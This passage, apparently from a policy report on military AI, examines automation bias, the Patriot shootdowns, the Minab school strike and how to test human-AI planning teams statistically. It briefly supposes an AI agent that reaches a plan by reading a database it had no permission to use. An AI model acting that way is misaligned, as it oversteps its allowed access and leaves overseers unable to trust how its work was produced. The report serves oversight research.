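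Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that a wargame can expose a dangerous tendency in a model but can't prove the model safe, because a model that behaves well in one game may not do so in another. Matlin therefore argues that no wargame involving language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin also points out that a model sometimes both plays the countries and determines what happens to them. In Rivera and colleagues' game, for instance, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily account of events, so its wording could have made later turns more or less hostile.

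### Why outcomes cannot show whether the advice was good

Nobody can rerun a crisis without the AI's advice to see whether the advice changed the outcome. The same limit applies to testing any strategy meant to deter an attack.

In medicine, researchers get round this problem by comparing averages over many similar patients. Doing the same for AI advice would take far more crises than governments face. Suppose one kind of advice leads to war in 10% of crises and another in 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 430 crises for each kind of advice, and they would have to assign the advice at random. Governments do not assign advice at random, and if they tended to ask for AI help only in their worst crises, the advice would look more dangerous than it was.

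The historical record of nuclear crises is even thinner. Payne points out that we have only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and that no crisis between great powers has ended in their use. That may be because leaders are deeply reluctant to use them, or because they have been lucky. If there had been 20 crises, each with a 14% risk of a nuclear attack, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still be about 5%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the risk in each crisis is low, and it can't show whether a model's estimate of 10% is wrong.

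Expert opinion is the obvious substitute, but experts disagree. Jensen and colleagues said they left human answers out of their 2026 benchmark partly because this disagreement would have required them to consult a wide range of people. Such answers would show how far a model departs from expert opinion, but not which was right. Lamparth and colleagues designed their game to have no best action.

Testers can still check some parts of strategic advice, such as whether the model gets the number of troops right, whether it gives the same recommendation when the question is reworded, and whether it considers negotiation. But a model could pass all these checks and recommend a threat that starts a war.

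## Can staff catch the AI's errors at the speed of operations?

An army that leaves every decision to a person relies on that person to notice when the software is wrong. In experiments, people often miss these errors, especially when they are busy and the software is usually right. There seem to be no public figures on how often military reviewers catch an AI system's errors in wartime.

### Why reliable software is hard to supervise

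Automation bias can lead an officer to miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, observed both mistakes among students in a simple flight simulator. Students with an automated aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, about two-thirds of the students using it followed the advice, although their instruments contradicted it.

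People who hand work to software can also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, an officer who sees only the software's estimate of the enemy's position may not notice that the northern scouts have gone silent, which someone plotting the scouts' reports would notice.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments on this problem. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall. But their situation awareness got worse, and they performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For the battalion at the bridge, this suggests more risk from software that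 recommends the boats than from software that only estimates where the enemy reserve is.

Those experiments concerned how much work the automation did. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, looked at how often it was right. Their participants flew a simulator and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability changed every ten minutes, but 33% when it stayed constant. People who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the other tasks were part of the problem.

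Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Software that makes fewer errors can therefore lead to more errors in approved plans. Suppose the battalion's software makes 50 flawed recommendations in every 1,000 and the staff catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. A new release makes only 30, but the staff comes to trust it and catches only 40%, so 18 get through. To do as well as before, the staff would have to catch at least two-thirds of the 30. These catch rates are invented, and a large enough improvement in the software would outweigh any loss of vigilance.

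Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The most experienced classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

### Do people defer to AI in security decisions?

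*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI might make some of them more likely to over-rely on it. But the participants were members of the public, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

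There is much less evidence about serving officers. The experiment with West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military training may help people use such advice appropriately, but cadets have little experience of command.

Reviewing an AI agent's work is probably harder than judging one aircraft. Richard and colleagues argue that agents are hard to supervise because they change over time, delegate work out of sight and leave people less time to intervene. They did not assess how well people supervise agents, because that would require experiments with human participants. They also point out that people can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance has a known baseline.

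Staff can also make the opposite mistake and reject good recommendations, which loses time and may leave them with worse plans. Kane and Chaudhry warn that precise coordinates and fluent prose can make officers defer too much, but also that officers will learn to bypass a model if nobody has mapped how it fails.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

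The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent towards the battery matched the software's criteria for such a missile. The aircraft also did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its own equipment was faulty.

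The crew therefore saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they had no link to their battalion headquarters and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

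The inquiry found several causes rather than blaming one person or one part of the system. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were broader than the threat from Iraq required, because they covered weapons from around the world. The Army had trained the crew to recognise general threats, but not to spot false alarms or the particular threats they would face in Iraq. The inquiry also criticised the identification procedures, the routing of aircraft and the lack of communications.

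Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile, but there was none. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers readied but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers allowed the system to fire by itself. This was a failure of the team as much as of the classification software, because the order had an effect the officer did not intend.

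In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between air defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

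John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, put more emphasis on the crews' uncritical trust in the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that putting a person at the controls is not enough, because people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods and need deep training to know when to override it. His argument also applies to planning software. Planners usually have more than a minute, but they have less time for each plan or target when the software produces them faster than people can read them.

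### How long could anyone spend on a target in Operation Epic Fury?

Kane and Chaudhry, drawing on press reports, write that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They say this was more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pentagon data show 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and a book they cite, *Project Maven*, gives a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day.

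There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a single queue of reviewers working without a break would have 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Ten queues working in parallel would have about 14 minutes. The other two figures work out as follows:

| Reported pace | Time per item, one queue | Time per item, ten queues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
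| 5,000 targets in a day | 17 seconds | 3 minutes |

These are averages from reported totals, and nobody has published how long officers actually spent. Several strikes may hit one target, and staffs may have examined some targets months or years before the campaign. Software can also put a target on a list without anyone approving a strike on it that day.

Adding reviewers would allow more time for each target, but the headquarters would need enough of them at every stage of review. If an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander each spent 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, the headquarters would need ten of each on duty around the clock. Ten more intelligence officers would be easier to find than ten commanders with the authority to approve a strike.

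The age of the information matters as well as the time available to review it. Fourteen minutes may be enough to check that a building matches its database entry, but if the entry is ten years old, the reviewer could confidently approve the wrong target.

### What caused the Minab school strike?

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab, southern Iran. At least one American missile hit the school, according to an investigation described in Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media have reported 168 dead, most of them children, while AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) cites Iranian officials as saying that more than 150 people died, including about 120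 schoolchildren.

Satellite images showed signs that the building was a school. The Washington Post (2026) and outside experts examined the images and found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States was responsible and had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the compound. It also found that US forces had failed to update and verify their intelligence and had acted recklessly, because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission interviewed 73 people about events in Iran, including the Iranian government's repression of protests, and used satellite images, photographs and video. But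 the US government did not answer its requests for information, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

The United States has not directly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. This is compatible with the UN finding, since someone can aim at a building without knowing it is a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, commander of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg reporting.

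The Pentagon had not published its investigation by September, so most accounts of what went wrong inside the military come from unnamed officials. Reuters was the first to report that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible, according to AsiaOne. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a similar preliminary finding, which the New York Times reported on 11 March. It also cites the report that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. In July, an official told KEYT that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

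Other reports describe specific warnings that people missed or ignored. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials, for reasons of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The platform used to develop targets contained such alerts. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

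These accounts do not fully agree. The UN mission wrote that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while officials quoted in the press said databases still listed the building as part of a naval base. Both could be true if the old listing made the new intelligence seem plausible, but no public document shows that this happened.

Whether AI played any part in choosing the school is also unknown. The Arms Control Association notes that critics have blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors in the campaign, but the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the strike. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Claude's reported use in the campaign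 does not show that it generated or ranked this target.

If the reports of outdated data are right, the case is still relevant to human-AI teams. Semafor points out that reviewers with the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with older ones. A reviewer who checks the software's recommendation against the database that produced it will find that they match, so this second check cannot catch an error in the data. An AI system could make this worse by turning old records into targets faster than people can recheck them, or it could help by comparing old and new satellite images itself.

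On 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission published its findings, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The five listed witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Their warning is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, but as outside experts they could not establish what happened at Minab.

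### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose a planning system makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are flawed, the same error rate as the best tool in DASH 3, which scored 97%. Reviewers who catch 80% of the flawed recommendations let 6 through, while reviewers who catch 40% let 18 through.

A headquarters can easily count how many recommendations its reviewers approve, but this number does not reveal their catch rate. Here are three cases with the same approval rate:

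| Flawed recommendations | Flawed ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Approval rate | Flawed ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 0 | 97.6% | 6 |
| 30 | 12 | 12 | 97.6% | 18 |
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 97.6% | 0 |

A 97.6% approval rate could mean that the software is good and the reviewers are careful, or that the reviewers reject a few recommendations more or less at random. To tell the difference, someone has to identify the flawed recommendations without relying on the original reviewers' decisions.

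A second team could re-examine a sample of the approved recommendations, but flawed ones are rare, so a small sample may contain none. A random sample of 100 would miss every flawed recommendation about 15% of the time if 18 had been approved, and about half the time if only 6 had. The second team would also need better information than the first, or it would repeat the same mistakes.

### Which remedies work?

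There is only weak evidence that explanations, the most obvious remedy, help staff catch an AI's errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation is more useful if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as the date of the satellite image used to identify a target.

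Showing the AI's uncertainty has had somewhat better results. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI. But the scores alone did not make their decisions more accurate, partly because people need to know something the AI doesn't to correct it. A confidence score also reflects only what the software takes into account. A system could report 99% confidence that a building matches its database entry even if the entry is ten years out of date. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, users went ahead after the targeting platform warned them about old intelligence.

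There is better evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think first, such as delaying the AI's advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a busy staff might try to bypass them.

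Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first also takes time. Sketching courses of action before opening the AI's draft is realistic for a staff with two days to plan a river crossing, but not for one with 86 seconds per target.

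Planting errors is the best way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays. If a headquarters hid 50 known errors among its recommendations and reviewers caught 40, the true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%; if they caught 20, between 28% and 54%. So 50 planted errors are enough to distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 40% one, which no approval rate could do.

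Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. The improvement came largely from a greater willingness to say a target was present, which also raises the number of false alarms. Planted errors measure only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer may catch every wrong coordinate and still miss a school that the database lists as a barracks. In live operations, the headquarters would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it.

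Software can help with checks that people have no time for. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. These changes address the reported cause more directly than an explanation or a confidence score would. But Maven cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases by itself, and no public results show how many errors the new checks catch. If officers come to assume that Maven has already checked every building, the new checks could create the same automation bias as the old recommendations.

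Limiting the workload has good experimental support, since people in the 1993 study caught nearly all the automation's failures when they had no other tasks. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls on states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within its users' cognitive capacities. The recommendation does not define a safe limit, and no experiment seems to have established one for targeting or planning.

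An army could measure how much time its staff need to catch the AI's errors by planting errors and giving reviewers different amounts of time. Suppose it found that they needed an hour per target to catch 80% of errors. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day would then take 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. With only 40 reviewers, the headquarters could give the full hour to 320 targets a day. It would have to postpone the rest or approve them with less review and catch fewer errors.

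## How is a human-AI team tested, and how much testing would be enough?

Planting errors in planning software's recommendations shows how well a staff reviews them. An army deciding whether to field the software also needs to know whether the staff and the software produce good plans together, and when and how often they fail.

### What the Pentagon's guides cover

The Pentagon tests new systems in two overlapping ways. Developmental testers look for faults while engineers are still building the system, and operational testers have typical users try it in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's main guides for AI date from 2024 and 2025 and use its earlier name, the Department of Defense.

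The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter them, and there are too many possible inputs to try. The guidebook advises testers to join a project early and to supplement trials with mathematical proofs about parts of the software. It leaves generative AI, which includes the language models that draft plans, to future editions.

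The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers machines that act physically on their own, such as drones. It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", which describes most planning software, though many of its methods would still suit such software. It also states that the Pentagon's models and measures of teaming between people and autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

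The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives operational testers binding instructions. Every test strategy must explain how testers will evaluate the human-machine team. Testers must find out, for example, whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. But the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI either. A planning tool built on a language model therefore falls outside the detailed procedures in all three documents, although testers can borrow from them.

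CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, offers broader advice in separate frameworks for testing AI models, their integration into larger systems, their use by people, and their performance in operations. The 2024 framework on use by people concerns human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to those who will work with it. It covers 13 topics, according to the Department of Defense's summary in the February guidebook. For instance, testers should check whether users know the system's limits and can understand its output when their workload suddenly rises. They should judge the training on ordinary soldiers, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

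CDAO found no ready-made measures for two of the 13 topics. One is whether the AI's explanations help people make decisions. The other is emergence, or behaviour that appears only when people and systems interact, which is the main reason for testing a team as a whole. CDAO advises letting participants act without a script and then investigating anything unexpected.

Other bodies have not filled these gaps. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard* for testing human-AI systems is still at the outline stage. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) looked at software that runs tests automatically and concluded that generative AI needed more research on what to measure and how to balance results on tasks with competing objectives. For example, a planner might save two hours but use more fuel.

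### What testers measure

Five measures matter most for a planning staff:

| Measure | Common instruments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | Expert scores, simulated battles, rule checks | A plan has no answer key |
| Time | A clock that runs from receiving the mission to issuing the order | It misses earlier work, such as cleaning up data |
| Workload | Questionnaires, performance on a second task, heart rate or eye movements | A low workload may mean that an officer has stopped checking |
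| Situation awareness | Pausing the exercise, blanking the screens and asking what is happening and what will happen next | The pauses interrupt the work, and the questions hint at what matters |
| Calibrated reliance | Comparing how often people accept sound and flawed recommendations | Testers must know which recommendations are flawed |

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the measures of workload and situation awareness as well established. Researchers had also devised many competing ways to measure trust, people's understanding of an AI system and the quality of its explanations, but had not yet shown which were reliable and valid. The admission in the September 2025 guidebook suggests that little had changed three years later.

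Even an established term like "workload" can cause confusion. Researchers usually use it for the mental effort a task demands of a person, while the Department of Defense's manual for operational testers uses it for how much work the system can handle. A "high workload" could therefore mean a strained operator in one report and a capable system in another.

Testers need two figures to measure calibrated reliance, because a staff that checks nothing can get a higher overall accuracy score than a careful one. Suppose 90 of the software's 100 recommendations are sound. A staff that accepts all of them makes the right decision 90 times. A careful staff that rejects nine of the ten flawed recommendations, but also ten sound ones, makes the right decision 89 times. Testers can see the difference only if they separately report the share of sound recommendations each staff accepted (100% against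 89%) and the share of flawed ones it rejected (0% against 90%).

Asking officers how much they trust the software would not replace these figures, because what officers believe about the software may differ from how they use it. An officer under time pressure may rely on software they distrust.

Testers can also study how a team communicates. The National Academies describe an experiment in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time the people also began to volunteer less, and the team coordinated less well. Testing the people and the AI separately would have missed this, because the people's behaviour changed only as they worked with the AI.

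### Testing the people as part of the system

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, propose that testers define the system to include everyone whose actions affect its performance, not just the software. They point out that many designs assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check this assumption and often ignore the chance that a person will overrule a correct recommendation.

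Helmer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right 95% of the time but makes errors that people struggle to fix. In practice, it may be less reliable than an AI that is right 90% of the time but works better with its users. An army that compared only the software could therefore buy the wrong one.

A simulation in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) supports the idea. A vehicle has to cross a mined area by road. A drone films the road ahead, a person or an AI judges whether it is clear, and one of them chooses the next road. The AI is faster, but its performance varies more with the terrain. Singh and Szajnfarber kept the technology the same and changed only how the person and the AI worked together. In one version the person had to approve the AI's judgements, and in another the AI could override the person when it was more confident.

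That change alone significantly altered the results. Some combinations scored outside the range between the person alone and the AI alone, so testing each separately would not have given a reliable range for the two together. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines also greatly changed how well some arrangements did relative to others.

When people are treated as part of the system, test results apply to a way of working as well as to the software. If an army tests its AI planner with staffs that sketch their own courses of action first, the results do not cover staffs that begin with the AI's draft. The army could also meet a performance requirement by training its staffs better instead of improving the software.

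Even people interested in human-centred testing do not yet agree on what it involves. Helmer and colleagues presented the idea at an international summit on military AI in Seoul and asked the audience, about a fifth of whom worked mainly in testing, what it involves. More people disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance with AI systems.

### How can testers tell whether a plan is good?

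A test oracle is an independent standard for judging whether a result is right. If the software must never send a tank over a bridge too weak to hold it, a table of tank weights and bridge load limits works as an oracle. No such table exists for the choice between attacking by road and crossing in boats. Both plans may be good, experienced officers may disagree about which is better, and the better one may still fail because of fog.

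As Richard and colleagues note, established test methods assume that someone can specify acceptable behaviour well enough to recognise it. AI agents make this harder because testers also have to judge how an agent reached its plan. An agent could produce an excellent plan after reading a database it had no permission to use, and a tester who scored only the plan would miss the problem.

Expert scoring is the nearest substitute for an oracle. Each judge scores the plans without knowing who or what wrote them and without hearing the other judges' views. Averaging several scores then reduces the effect of individual quirks. If any two judges' scores have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k judges is

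reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where 1 would mean that a second, similar panel would give matching scores. If r is 0.5, a single judge has a reliability of 0.5 and a panel of four has 0.8. But more judges cannot correct a bias that they all share. Officers who learned the same doctrine may all mark down an unusual plan that would have worked. Panels are also expensive. Four judges who spent half an hour on each of 2,000 plans would need 4,000 hours.

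Simulation can separate a plan's quality from luck. If one plan takes a bridge in 80 of 100 simulated battles and another in 60, the first is probably better, at least against the simulated enemy. The result depends on what the simulator includes and what the scoring rewards. A simulator without civilians cannot penalise a plan that endangers them, and COA-GPT's scoring listed no points for taking the objective.

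Developers may also tune a planner, deliberately or not, to the quirks of a simulator they know. The Department of Defense's manual guards against a similar problem by requiring a set of test data that developers never see. Testers of a planner could likewise keep some scenarios and simulated enemies secret.

Rule checks are the cheapest and most exact substitute. A program can check every plan for fuel, gun ranges, bridge weights and units ordered to be in two places at once, but it cannot judge whether a permitted order is wise. Richard and colleagues compare two orders that each reassign a unit. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorted orders by type would put both in the same class and might try only the harmless one. A program that checked only availability and travel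 time would approve both orders.

Testers can also check how a plan changes when the problem changes, even if they don't know the right plan. The Department of Defense's February guidebook lists this method as metamorphic testing. If a tester adds a second enemy battalion on the far bank, the planner's estimate of friendly losses should not fall. If the tester only renames the companies, the recommended crossing should stay the same. Because a language model's answers can vary even when the problem doesn't, the tester must run both versions many times and compare the averages.

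These methods work best in sequence, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. A program can check every plan against the rules, a simulator can run those that pass, and experts can concentrate on the plans that remain and on cases where the simulator's result looks odd. For a battalion attack, this might come close to an oracle. It would not for a strategy of deterrence, because the rules determine little about whether the strategy is good, the simulator has to rely on guesses about how foreign leaders think, and the experts disagree.

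### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose the testers agree on what counts as a failure, such as an approved plan that breaks a firm rule or that most of a panel considers unworkable. They then run n trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

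(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and a run of 3,000 supports the claim that it is under 0.1%. If one trial fails, supporting the 1% claim takes about 470 trials instead of 300.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the team makes decisions. A headquarters that approves one plan a week would expect, at worst, a failure about every two years. If it approved 1,000 recommendations a day, it could expect up to ten failures a day.

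The calculation assumes independent trials, but an army would probably ask each crew to solve several problems. If a crew misunderstands how the software handles fuel, it may repeat the mistake in every plan. Twenty problems solved by one crew therefore contain less information than one problem solved by each of 20 crews. Statisticians adjust for this with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

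Here m is the number of problems per crew, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same crew. With 20 problems per crew and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The testers therefore need 6.7 times as many runs, or roughly 2,000 runs by 100 crews instead of 300 independent trials. Supporting a claim of "under 0.1%" would take about 20,000 runs by 1,000 crews.

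The adjustment is approximate, because the formula was designed for estimating averages, not for a test with no failures. The correlation of 0.3 is also only an assumption, and a fairly pessimistic one. With a failure rate of 1%, it means that a crew that has failed once has a 31% chance of failing on any other problem. Lower values reduce the burden considerably:

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Runs for "under 1%" | Crews, at 20 problems each |
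|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 585 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 870 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 2,010 | 101 |

A small pilot test could give a rough idea of the correlation before an army committed itself to a full trial.

Giving each crew more problems would not much reduce the number of crews needed. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 problems each would lower it only from 101 to about 92, and no number of problems could bring it below 90. Giving each crew only five problems would cut the total to 660 runs but raise the number of crews to 132.

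The number of available participants is usually the tightest limit on testing. Helmer and colleagues expect that testers of most systems can get tens of participants at best. Suppose 50 officers form ten crews of five, and each crew solves 20 problems without failure. If results from the same crew have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 runs provide about as much evidence as 30 independent trials. That supports only the claim that fewer than one plan in ten fails.

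The test problems are also a sample. If all 100 crews work on the same 20 problems, the 2,000 runs provide much less information about other problems than about those 20. Even if the crews failed on none of the 20, they could still fail on as many as 14% of all the problems they might meet. Giving different crews different problems would reduce this risk but make the crews harder to compare.

### Why the number of conditions grows so fast

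The calculation so far treats all trials as tests of the same thing. Suppose an army cares about ten kinds of mission, four levels of crew experience, three versions of the AI model and five ways the enemy might behave. That makes 600 combinations, and supporting "under 1%" separately for each would take 1.2 million runs. For autonomous systems, where weather, terrain and bystanders also vary, the Department of Defense estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

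Testers can cover these conditions with fewer tests by using a pairwise design, in which every pair of conditions appears together at least once. One test might include a novice crew with the newest model, and another a novice crew against an enemy who feints. In this example, 50 tests would be enough to cover every pair. They could expose faults caused by two conditions together, but might miss a fault that occurs only when a novice crew, the newest model and a feint are combined. They would also give little information about how often rare failures occur.

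AI agents also complicate testing because they choose which sources to consult. If testers change the weather to see how it affects the plan, the agent may also consult different sources. Richard and colleagues point out that testers then can't easily tell whether the new weather or the new information changed the plan. Recording every source the agent consults would help testers notice when the sources have changed, and repeating the test with the sources held fixed could help them separate the two causes.

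Crews also change during testing. A crew will probably use the software better on its twentieth problem than on its first, so its average score mixes beginner and practised performance. Crews also remember earlier problems, so whichever method they try second has an advantage, as the software may have had in DASH 1.

Careful testers let crews practise before the scored trials, use different problems of similar difficulty, and have half the crews start with the software and half without it. Even with these precautions, a week of testing would miss slower changes, because people may check every recommendation that week but hardly any after six months of good advice.

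### Can simulated users stand in for officers?

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person, so testers can run thousands of trials overnight. In Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield study, some simulated users followed simple rules about trust. One, which had to approve the AI's judgements, accepted them more readily each time the AI was right and became 20% stricter after the vehicle hit a mine.

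Such rules are easy to inspect and change, but a real officer might not behave as they say. The officer might blame the mine on bad luck, or stop using the AI altogether. A language model could play a more lifelike officer, but models were poor substitutes for particular people in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame. If the simulated officer and the planner used the same model, the officer might also approve the planner's mistakes because they shared blind spots.

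Helmer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was not yet a validated way to simulate human-AI teams. The National Academies warn that a simulation without real-world uncertainty leaves out something essential. They cite an AI system for detecting eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of conditions its developers discovered only there.

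Simulated users are therefore more useful for finding ways a team might fail than for proving that failures are rare. If thousands of simulated crews struggle when a report arrives late in the planning, testers can give real crews the same problem. They could also check the simulation by using it to predict the results of the next ten real crews before those crews begin.

### Testing in stages

Staged testing saves people's time by removing bad software before they see it. An army might start by running the planner alone on thousands of problems and rejecting any release that broke a firm rule. Next, a few staffs would use a release that passed in a simulator, with planted errors. Finally, full headquarters would use it in an exercise against a human opponent.

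This resembles what the Department of Defense calls live, virtual and constructive testing. Live tests use real people and equipment, virtual tests put real people in simulators, and constructive tests simulate the people too.

Results from the early stages can also help estimate the final failure rate:

team's failure rate ≈ share of drafts that are flawed × share of flawed drafts that the staff approves

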